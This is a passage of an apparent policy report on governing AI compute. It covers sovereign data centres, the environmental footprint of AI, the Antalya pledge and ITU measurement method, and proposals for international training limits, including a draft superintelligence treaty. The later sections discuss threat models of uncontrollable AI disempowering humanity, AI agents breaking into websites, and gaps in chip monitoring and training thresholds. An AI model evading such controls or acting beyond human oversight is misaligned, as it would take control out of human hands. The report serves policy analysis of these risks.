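The World Economic Forum recommends that any agreement settle immunities, dispute resolution, requests for data, commercial use and the guest country's right to move its systems elsewhere. It also suggests protecting the guest's access for a fixed period if demand surges in the host country. This protection matters more for AI than for Estonia's backups, because a host short of electricity will be tempted to give its own users priority.

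These arrangements leave several legal gaps. Governments have no agreed definition of sovereign control, so each pair has to negotiate its own. A host can repeal its own statute more easily than it can leave a treaty, and neither a statute nor a treaty binds other countries. If an American company ran an Estonian system in Luxembourg, an American court could still order the company to produce data. The guest can reduce this risk by choosing an operator from the host country or its own, and by holding the encryption keys. The choice of host also matters because a small state has few ways to enforce its rights if the host breaks the agreement.

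### Water, electricity and emissions

Computing done within a country uses that country's power and water. Syed and colleagues modelled this for the United Arab Emirates, Bangladesh, India and Kenya. They assumed a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, whose servers draw 1.31 megawatts, running at full power all year. In their main case, the whole site uses 1.8 times as much electricity as the servers, which is typical of ordinary business data centres in hot climates. To estimate emissions, they multiplied the site's electricity use by each national grid's average emissions per unit of electricity.

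| Country | Grid emissions (grams of CO2 per kWh) | Cluster's CO2 (tonnes a year) | Water for evaporative cooling (million litres a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 696 | 14,330 | 32.0 |
| India | 670 | 13,795 | 22.9 |
| Emirates | 468 | 9,624 | 34.3 |
| Kenya | 95 | 1,964 | 13.7 |

Kenya's emissions are low because its grid runs mostly on geothermal, hydro and wind power. In Sweden the same cluster would emit 412 tonnes, about a thirty-fifth of the Bangladeshi figure. The real difference could be larger, because the Swedish estimate assumes the same inefficient building. The estimate would fall to about 275 tonnes at the 1.2 ratio of a new hyperscale site.

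The water estimates are less certain. Syed and colleagues cite a range of 1.8 to 3 litres per kilowatt-hour for evaporative cooling, but their Kenyan figure implies only 1.2. Cooling technology also affects water use more than the country does. Immersing the chips in liquid would cut the Emirati cluster's use from 34.3 million litres to 0.57 million.

A single cluster of this size is a small burden. Its emissions would be about 0.01% of Bangladesh's total, and in the Emirates it would use less water than 200 residents, at the local rate of 500 litres each a day. But if the whole Abu Dhabi campus used evaporative cooling at the modelled rate, it would need about 73 billion litres a year, as much as 400,000 residents, compared with about 1.2 billion litres with immersion cooling. Desalination, which takes a lot of energy, supplies 42% of the Emirates' drinking water.

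Syed and colleagues conclude that no country can simultaneously maximise sovereignty, minimise environmental harm and keep water and power affordable for its citizens. Their four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and a country with plenty of clean power and water, such as Norway, might come close. For poorer countries, Syed and colleagues recommend small models, shared regional sites and adapting existing models. They estimate that adapting a model on eight chips for a week uses about a forty-thousandth of the energy needed to train a leading one.

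Just Security is more optimistic, arguing that governments seeking control over AI will build wind and solar power because other countries can't cut off the supply of wind or sunlight. That is plausible for a country that imports its fuel. But the Emirates have their own gas and India has its own coal, so their most secure source of electricity may also be a polluting one.

### Duplication, cost and imported chips

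Heyes objects that keeping data and computing within borders forces companies to duplicate infrastructure. Large cloud companies save money by moving work between sites to keep machines busy. If a national data centre keeps its chips busy 35% of the time and a global company keeps its chips busy 70% of the time, the national one costs nearly twice as much per useful hour. China and Russia have large domestic companies that can build local facilities anyway, but foreign companies may skip a small market that requires them, leaving it with less computing than before.

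Supporters reply that only some work needs national control, and that neighbours can share capacity. Eighteen member states are joining EuroHPC in buying time at the gigafactories, and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create a federation through which public bodies could lend each other idle capacity. This answers much of the objection for the EU, but it helps less where neighbours do not trust each other.

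Restricting suppliers can also raise prices and lower quality. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that the rules might push public bodies towards certified providers that cannot handle serious AI work. The proposed law lets an authority buy outside the four levels if no adequate certified service exists, if a similar tender in the previous year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. These exceptions protect hospitals from having to buy bad software, but officials who prefer their current American supplier could also use them often.

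The hardest objection to answer is that nearly every sovereign data centre runs on imported chips. A government that buys Nvidia hardware to escape American control then depends on a chip company instead of a cloud company. But a cloud provider can close an account in minutes, whereas a country that owns its chips can keep using them after losing access to new ones, provided that nobody can disable them remotely and local engineers can maintain them. On a four-year replacement cycle, it would lose about a quarter of its capacity each year, which leaves time to negotiate or find another supplier.

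Just Security points to the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis. Its members must hold emergency oil reserves and act together in a shortage. Countries could similarly promise each other computing time if one of them were cut off. Idle chips make a poor reserve because, unlike oil, they become obsolete. A better reserve would be machines that normally do work that can wait, such as scientific simulations, and that governments could switch to hospitals and power grids in an emergency.

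## The case for limiting the environmental cost

A data centre can serve users anywhere, but it draws on the water and electricity supplies of the people who live near it. Environment ministries, campaigners and several UN agencies argue that AI burdens people who gain little from it. They also argue that a country acting alone will hesitate to set strict rules, because developers can build elsewhere. They want governments to agree first on how to measure the damage, and then on standards for reducing it.

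### Carbon, water and land

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), a report by the UN University's water institute (UNU-INWEH), estimates that data centres of all kinds used 448 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and could use 945 by 2030. Generating that much would emit the equivalent of 399 million tonnes of CO2, or 422 grams per kilowatt-hour. That rate is close to today's world average, so the forecast seems to assume that data centres will get no cleaner power than other users. Even then, these emissions would be less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

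UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) estimates that the water footprint in 2030 would match the basic domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa. At 20 litres a person each day, a low standard, that comes to about 9.5 trillion litres a year, or 10 litres per kilowatt-hour. Evaporative cooling uses less than a third of that, so most of the water must go to generating the electricity, for instance through evaporation from reservoirs behind dams. Electricity generation probably also accounts for most of the land footprint, since server halls could not fill 14,500 square kilometres. Rules on cooling alone would therefore leave most of the water and land footprints unaddressed.

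Carbon dioxide warms every country wherever a power station emits it, so emissions are an international matter. Water shortages are mostly local, so the case for international water rules depends on whether countries compete for data centres by relaxing their own rules. CIBSE Journal's *UN reveals environmental costs of AI infrastructure* reports that the institute wants global standards to weaken the incentive to shift the burden abroad. That incentive is stronger under some rules than others. Delay is as expensive as the Carnegie model suggests, so slow environmental reviews could send a developer to another country. A duty to report water use would probably cost too little to make a developer move.

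Some African officials expect their countries to bear the environmental cost of AI. Nation's *Kenya scores big at UNEA-7* quotes Deborah Barasa, Kenya's environment minister, rejecting an "old extractive model" of "cheap land and water in the Global South, and value captured elsewhere". Most AI computing is still in rich countries, so her warning is mainly about future construction. Climate policy could add to the pressure on countries like Kenya. Syed and colleagues estimate that moving a cluster from India to Kenya would cut its emissions by about 86%. The whole world would benefit from the lower emissions, while Kenya would supply the land, water and electricity.

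### Earlier texts from Baku, Paris and Nairobi

The first broad text on the subject was the Declaration on Green Digital Action, which came from the COP29 climate conference in Baku in November 2024 and covered digital technology in general. ITU's *COP29 Digitalisation Day ‘hardwires’ the digital technology sector for climate action* reported more than 1,000 endorsements from governments, companies and other organisations. Google and Alibaba were among the companies that joined the high-level talks, according to TM Forum's *Telcos in spotlight as COP29 tackles tech's climate impact*.

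Three months later, participants in the Paris AI Action Summit discussed AI and energy, a first for the AI summits according to the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency. Around the time of the summit, France, the UN Environment Programme and the ITU started the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which brings together governments, companies and researchers. The coalition's *Towards a coordinated global approach to AI environmental sustainability standardization* warns that competing groups could produce contradictory methods. It adds that few experts know both AI and environmental assessment, and that good data are scarce.

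Kenya, a founding member of the coalition, took the issue to the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in December 2025. Armenia and the European Union co-sponsored its draft resolution. Early versions called for the UN Environment Programme to study AI systems across their life cycle, from mining the metals to scrapping the machines. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted the phrase "life cycle" removed, and the final text omits it, along with the earlier references to AI's energy and water use. Saudi Arabia and Iran wanted funding to come mainly from rich countries, while Britain and the EU wanted it to come from all sources. The governments settled on encouraging partnerships.

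The UN Environment Assembly asked the UN Environment Programme for a report on AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts. In the Council of the EU's internal *Assessment of UNEA-7*, European officials called the result "less ambitious than what we had hoped for" but valued the clear mandate. The Assembly does not meet again until December 2027.

### What the Antalya pledge contains

Turkey, the host of COP31, and the ITU launched a voluntary pledge on 16 November 2026. Any government, company or other organisation may sign COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, and those who dislike it can stay away, so its drafters did not need consensus. They could restore the words that negotiators had removed in Nairobi, including "lifecycle" and AI's growing demand for electricity and water. Signatories commit to action in four areas:

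- **Infrastructure and hardware:** using more zero- and low-emission power, cooling efficiently, fitting data centres into the grid and "appropriately allocating" the cost of upgrades such as new transmission lines.
- **Design and purchasing:** applying recognised environmental standards when they develop or buy AI, and reusing or recycling hardware.
- **Measurement:** supporting common ways to assess and report the impact of AI systems.
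- **AI for climate action:** providing money, computing, data and training, especially to poorer countries, for uses such as disaster warnings.

In every area, the measures follow the words "for example by", so a signatory can choose different ones. According to the text, the objectives are "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and "create no new obligations". The fourth area addresses the demand for shared compute, and its inclusion may have helped to attract governments that have few data centres to regulate.

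In an annex, governments can tick further commitments that interest them. Companies and other non-state signatories have a separate annex, from which they must choose at least one commitment, according to The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026). The government options include the following.

| Option | Commitment | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Request that AI providers disclose energy and environmental data | Whether a provider may decline |
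| A2 | Publish an inventory of the digital sector's energy use and emissions | When it will include AI |
| B1 | Require AI infrastructure to run on zero- and low-emission energy | When the requirement takes full effect |
| B2 | Adopt guidelines or purchasing rules on efficiency, water, repair and waste | Whether anyone must follow the guidelines |
| C1 | Train people in skills for sustainable AI | How many people |

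Option B1 is the strongest, because a government that carried it out would have to change its laws or permits. But all five options contain the word "progressively", and none has a deadline or a number. The pledge invites signatories to review their collective progress at each climate conference from COP32, in late 2027, until 2030.

### How the ITU method measures a footprint

Option A1 depends on a common method of measurement. ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025) reviewed existing approaches and found large inconsistencies and widespread reliance on indirect estimates of energy use. ITU then worked with ETSI, a European standards body, on a shared method. ITU's *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026) came out in February as Recommendation L.1801, and the Antalya pledge cites it. ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact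 of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) has the same technical content.

The analyst first chooses a functional unit, a fixed amount of useful work. For a chatbot, this could be a set number of tokens in the question, the answer and the model's hidden reasoning, at a stated quality. The analyst then collects data on energy, hardware and transport for every stage from raw materials to disposal. Initial training counts as production and answering questions counts as use, and reports must show the two separately.

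Many users share a data centre and a model, so the next step is to divide the impact among them. Analysts can divide a data centre's impact by energy or time. They spread a model's training over the answers they expect it to give. Suppose training used 50 million kilowatt-hours, each answer uses 0.5 watt-hours, and the company expects 500 billion answers:

50 billion watt-hours ÷ 500 billion answers + 0.5 = 0.6 watt-hours per answer

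At 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, an answer that uses 0.6 watt-hours causes 0.24 grams of emissions, excluding those from making the chips. If the company expects only 100 billion answers, the estimate rises to 1 watt-hour and 0.4 grams per answer. An optimistic sales forecast therefore lowers a model's estimated emissions per answer. ETSI requires analysts to document such assumptions and test how much the result depends on them.

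The choice of emissions figure matters even more. ETSI tells analysts to prefer "market-based" data, which reflect the electricity a company has chosen to buy, over the local grid average. A company with enough wind-power contracts could report almost no emissions from electricity, even if gas plants supply its data centre on calm nights. Such contracts can help finance new wind farms, but residents near the gas plant would learn more from the local figure. ETSI recommends a broad assessment but requires only climate impact, leaving water, land and minerals optional.

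The method also covers only individual systems. Neither version explains how to add their footprints up into a national total, so a government that selects option A2 will need another method for the AI part of its inventory. The footprint per answer can also fall while the total grows. If a company halves the energy per answer but gives three times as many answers, its energy consumption rises by half.

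### Who signed, and what critics want

Endorsement counts from the launch differ slightly. Head Topics' *COP31 Launches Antalya AI Pledge and Global Guidance on AI Transparency* reported 80 endorsements and about ten countries. The Korea Times' *COP31 AI pledge fails to lure US Big Tech*, published later that week, reported 90 endorsements, nine of them from countries. By early December, Discover Magazine (2026) listed 11 governments: Algeria, Andorra, Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Luxembourg, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Korea, Turkey and Uganda.

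Neither the United States nor China, which together have most of the world's AI compute, had signed the pledge. The European Union had not signed as a bloc. Alibaba was the only very large technology company to sign. It already knew the ITU method because it and Nokia had given input on data collection while the standard was being drafted. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also signed, but its signature does not commit those companies to the pledge.

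Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but told The Korea Times that it aims to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Carbon intensity means emissions per unit of electricity, so if Amazon met this target but tripled its electricity use over the same period, its emissions from electricity would rise by about 5%.

Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, said the pledge set the right direction but "lacks the accountability mechanisms" to steer countries and companies. Julie Cerqueira of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, said voluntary standards were not enough. Jill McArdle of Beyond Fossil Fuels feared that the pledge would make existing practices look environmentally friendly.

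The sponsors present the pledge as a beginning. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, quotes COP31's president, Murat Kurum, on bringing governments and companies together to commit to "practical ways" of using technology for climate action. The ITU told The Korea Times that it was talking to major technology companies and would keep the pledge open until COP32. There is a reasonable case for starting this way, because governments cannot enforce a limit without an agreed way to measure it, and the ITU method is less than a year old.

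That defence would be stronger if the annual review covered each signatory. A review of collective progress lets a company that has done nothing share the credit with those that have acted. Signatories could fix much of this without a treaty if each published a yearly report on the commitments it chose. At COP31, an initiative co-chaired by the UN, UNESCO and Brazil launched separate guidance that is also non-binding but goes further on disclosure. The initiative calls on governments to require footprint data from AI providers, and on companies to publish the data in a form that outsiders can verify.

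### Planning guides and city permits

India and France took a gentler approach at the New Delhi summit, where they led the group that wrote the Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group's *Playbook for Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure*. The working group treats environmental limits as obstacles to AI's growth. It names two: too little clean, reliable power, and a habit of building data centres near users and good connections even where water is scarce. It then suggests a path for each of four kinds of country:

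- "AI-Energy Accelerators" use demand from data centres to attract investment in clean power and the grid.
- "AI Scalers" make their systems more efficient because they cannot expand supply quickly.
- "Clean Power Players" sell low-carbon computing to others.
- "AI Foundation Builders" start with small, suitable models and add infrastructure later.

The playbook can help a planning ministry connect decisions that separate departments often make alone. But the working group chose not to prescribe anything, and the governments at New Delhi only took note of the playbook. The playbook also offers little help when national and local interests conflict. For example, a "Clean Power Player" might earn money and reduce global emissions by hosting data centres in a district that is short of water.

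Mayors have more direct power over such cases, since many city governments control zoning and building permits. On 23 June 2026, 41 mayors representing more than 90 million people launched the Global Urban Data Centres Pact, according to C40 Cities' *Mayors from around the world unite in call for sustainable urban data* (2026). C40, an alliance of nearly 100 cities working on climate change, counts more than 1,700 data centres in its member cities. Deccan Chronicle's *40 Mayors Worldwide Approve Pact on Data Centre Growth* (2026) reports that C40 expects data centre development to grow by over 40% in 50 of those cities.

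*Cities launch global data centre pact as AI demand grows* (Andrews, 2026) lists Chicago, Seattle, Miami and Phoenix among the founders, so the pact has members in the United States, whose government stayed away from Antalya. The mayors set common standards on clean energy, site selection, water use and community benefit. *The data centre industry has a new negotiating partner* (Capacity, 2026) describes these standards as conditions for accepting data centres. A developer that wants a fast connection to a city's businesses may have to meet these conditions, but one building a site to train AI models can more easily go to the countryside, where land is cheap. If a strict city drives a project just beyond its boundary, its mayor will have no say over the permit, though its residents may still share the grid and the water supply with the data centre.

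## The case for an international limit on AI computing

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to agree on a cap on how much computing data centres do, which environmental standards for power and water would not set. They fear that a large enough training run will produce artificial superintelligence, a system much better than people at every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it.

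The fear comes from how companies make AI systems. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, without engineers writing its goals line by line, and nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to know how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built this way could permanently disempower humanity and probably cause its extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long held this view, and many AI researchers think the danger is smaller. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. These estimates are opinions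 rather than measurements, but the case for a limit does not require catastrophe to be likely, since regulators reject far smaller risks from nuclear power stations.

Advocates want an international limit on AI computing because a country that paused AI development alone would soon lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months of an American pause. If only the United States and China paused, the next contender would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

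### Why compute rather than code or data

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out what became the standard argument for governing AI through compute, based on four properties. Large-scale AI development is detectable, because thousands of chips in one place draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver them, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and calculations. Very few companies make the chips, so a government tracing who has them can start with a short list of suppliers.

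*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares the chip industry with the nuclear one. Each dual-use item under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The comparison is less favourable to a limit after the chips leave the factory, because few businesses have a use for enriched uranium, whereas the hyperscalers own millions of AI chips and use most of them for ordinary commercial work.

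Governments would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, so regulators use the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. The European Union's AI Act does this, and so did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both required companies to report or manage risks, but neither forbade any training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that both also relied on companies' own figures. An international limit would depend much more heavily on the same measure.

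### Licence, pause or prohibition

Four proposals show how differently advocates would use a threshold.

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who wrote his paper in September 2024, would license large training runs. He proposes four institutions:

- National regulators would require companies to give notice of their largest training runs, and eventually to obtain approval for them.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check the national systems and help members share the benefits of AI.
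- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let only countries with certified regulation import advanced chips.
- The United States, its allies and their companies would carry out the largest training runs together.

Belfield's plan therefore restricts who may train the largest models, and under what conditions, more than it restricts their size. Governments could begin it without China, because his joint project would seek agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. He expects building the institutions to take years or decades.

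In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping all AI training above a threshold. Mechanisms in chips would halt a training run at a set number of operations, registries would track each chip and its buyer, and laws would restrict exports or production. They think a pause would fail if any of the three were missing. They do not assume that the technology is ready or that governments are willing, so their paper is best read as a technical specification for a pause that others would have to decide on.

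The proposal also includes a way to keep the threshold up to date. If a new model matched last year's best on a broad set of tests but took half as much computation to train, an expert panel would lower the threshold, perhaps by half, with an extra margin because the tests are imprecise.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) recommends a conditional treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold under strict oversight. A network of government safety institutes could order a pause if the risk became unacceptable. Ansari notes that the treaty would also let the parties verify each other's compliance.

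Scher and colleagues want a prohibition from the start. They disagree with advocates of a conditional treaty mainly about whether tests will reveal danger in time. If tests can do so, a conditional treaty sacrifices far fewer benefits, because useful models can keep improving until a real danger appears. Scher and colleagues reply that evaluators might recognise a dangerous system only after it exists, and that governments would then have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one.

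### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues drafted their proposal as a treaty of 15 articles with commentary. Article I commits each party not to develop superintelligence or let anyone within its borders do so. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test an AI for that ability, the treaty would presume that anyone who trains AI above its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

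Article III creates the monitoring body. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the limits. Either council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

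Article IV sets three limits on training:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, further training of an existing model is illegal.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

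The top limit is about a hundredth of the computing needed to train a leading model. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, and people could keep using them. Adapting an open model to Yoruba would need no permission, because it takes less than a hundredth of the lowest limit. India's Sarvam could not use its full allocation of subsidised chips on one model, because running them for six months would use about 26 times the limit. A prohibition would therefore allow much of what poorer countries need from AI, but it would end most attempts to build a large national model from scratch.

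Under Article V, each party has 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a facility it has declared to the technical body. Owners keep their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists, but a standard Nvidia rack of 72 current chips is well over the limit.

The size of the cluster and the limits on training have to fit together. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of that speed, which is realistic but optimistic. For the largest cluster that an owner need not declare:

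16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

The same calculation gives the other times in this table. The last column assumes that a very large site works just as efficiently.

| Limit | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (permission needed) | 7.3 days | 1.7 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training of existing models) | 73 days | 17 minutes |
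| 10^24 FLOP (ban on all training) | 2 years | 2.8 hours |

The treaty concentrates on large sites because they could train an illegal model in an afternoon, while a small cluster would need two years, long enough to discourage most people. The weak point is the middle limit, which covers further training of existing models. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could download a powerful open model and exceed that limit in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues say that the size at which clusters must be declared might have to fall to eight H100s, which would double the time to about five months. That still seems short.

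Articles VI to XI cover chip production, inspections, research and disputes. No party could sell AI chips to a country outside the agreement without special authorisation, which gives other countries a strong reason to join. Article XII, the most drastic, lets a party sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort to stop someone from building superintelligence, whether or not the target country has joined.

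Article XV allows a party to withdraw with 12 months' notice, in language common in arms control treaties. It also requires the country to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving, or make them permanently inoperable, which few governments would accept. Article XII continues to apply to the country after it leaves. The condition might work against a small state, but it is hard to see who would enforce it against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest devices that would let each of the two powers shut down the other's chips, but do not include them in the treaty.

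### Better algorithms need fewer chips

The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone could then train such a model in a week on 16 H100s, without permission. Regulators could tighten the limits to keep pace, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, because the largest cluster people could own without declaring it would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one within three years.

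Article VIII of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to track through interviews, employment records and whistleblowers. But the ban would also cover publishing and teaching the forbidden work, so it could affect many more people. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences.

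This reply weakens the original case for limiting compute. Advocates chose chips because ideas are hard to control, yet a limit on chips lasts only a few years unless governments control ideas too. A temporary limit could still be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or companies learned to spread training across many sites.

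Later developments have also undermined one of the draft's assumptions. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because they judged that running the models of August 2025 could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If existing models can do much of the research, an agreement would also have to restrict what people run on chips they already have, which Scher and colleagues say would need more intrusive controls.

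### Would the great powers accept a limit?

Neither the United States nor China shows much sign of supporting an international limit on AI computing. American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". President Trump has similar suspicions about China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that "they want to stop our progress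 because we're leading".

Both suspicions have a basis. Scher and colleagues concede that a cap at 10^24 FLOP would erase the American lead in training new models. A cap above what Chinese companies can reach but below what American companies plan would restrict only the American companies.

Supporters point out that rivals have sometimes accepted numerical limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But those treaties restricted weapons that only governments bought, while a limit on training would restrict some of the world's most valuable companies. The naval treaty also lasted only until the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

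The better reply is that governments can change their minds quickly. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing Biden's talks with China until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic produced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Within weeks, American officials were discussing an emergency channel with Beijing. A worse scare might move them further, and Scher and colleagues want a draft agreement ready if that happens. They also propose reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with measures that increase trust and transparency.

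### Who would control the monitor?

A body that knows the location of every large chip cluster and can forbid research would have a great deal of power. Under the draft, the United States and China would hold most of it. A French company would need both American and Chinese approval to train even a medium-sized model. Other members could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. Either the United States or China could also block a surprise inspection on its own territory, because the council must approve each one by consensus. Each would then depend on its intelligence services to detect violations by the other.

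Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control it. They also say that narrow legal powers and public reporting could limit abuse by the monitor. This is a fair answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade a government that doubts that forecast. It also does not explain why the other 190 or so countries should have no vote. The draft allows new council members only if the two founders agree.

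Belfield's agency would have wider membership and a duty to share benefits, which might make it more acceptable to developing countries. But the most advanced training would take place in a US-led project, so China would have good reason to see the agency as a way of making American dominance permanent.

### What governments are discussing

Official talks between the United States and China have so far covered accidents, military use and testing, and none of their published results mentions a limit on compute. The most concrete early result was an agreement, reached in Peru in November 2024, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

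At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", which is unrelated to the narrower meaning researchers give the word. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define "incident". It also quotes Kratsios, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An agency of the kind that Belfield or Scher and colleagues propose would be a form of global governance.

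In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that the channel could carry a warning when an AI agent breaks into websites in the other country. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report such events. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

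Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI but no breakthrough. In *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Frudd (2026) reports that Trump told a reporter both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly go beyond what Trump described.

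The United States limits China's computing through its own export rules. It tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen meeting to cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* shows that Bessent treated this as separate from the military understanding. Chinese officials may find the two harder to separate, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the dialogue's relationship to export controls among the unresolved questions.

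Britain has the broader proposal. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes G20 leaders will adopt when Britain hosts them in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
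- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four guardrails limits compute. The third is closest to the early stages of Belfield's plan, in which outside experts test models before anyone restricts them. The AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami summit in mid-December, and these could in principle use compute thresholds to decide which models need checking. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than Burnham in a November essay calling for measures to manage the pace of the most advanced AI development.

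Burnham needs Trump's agreement in the G20 even for the four guardrails. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He later talked of moderate regulation, which leaves some room for a generally worded agreement.

Supporters of a limit can still count the incident channel as progress, because Scher and colleagues include hotlines between American and Chinese officials among the steps governments could take now. They also list finding out where the world's AI chips are and sharing the locations of large data centres. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to do that.

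## Whether controlling chips controls who can use them

Governments that want to keep compute among trusted partners, and campaigners who want an international limit on training, both assume that controlling where chips go also controls who can use them. Governments that want to share compute rely on nearly the opposite assumption, because renting foreign chips can help a poor country only if using them remotely is easier than importing them.

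Customers can easily use chips in another country. They send data and code to a data centre by cable, pay by the hour and download the result. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under 15 minutes. The operator can cut a customer off halfway through a training run, but a customer who has already downloaded the model keeps it even after losing access to the chips. Serving a model to millions of people is easier to interrupt, because it requires chips every day.

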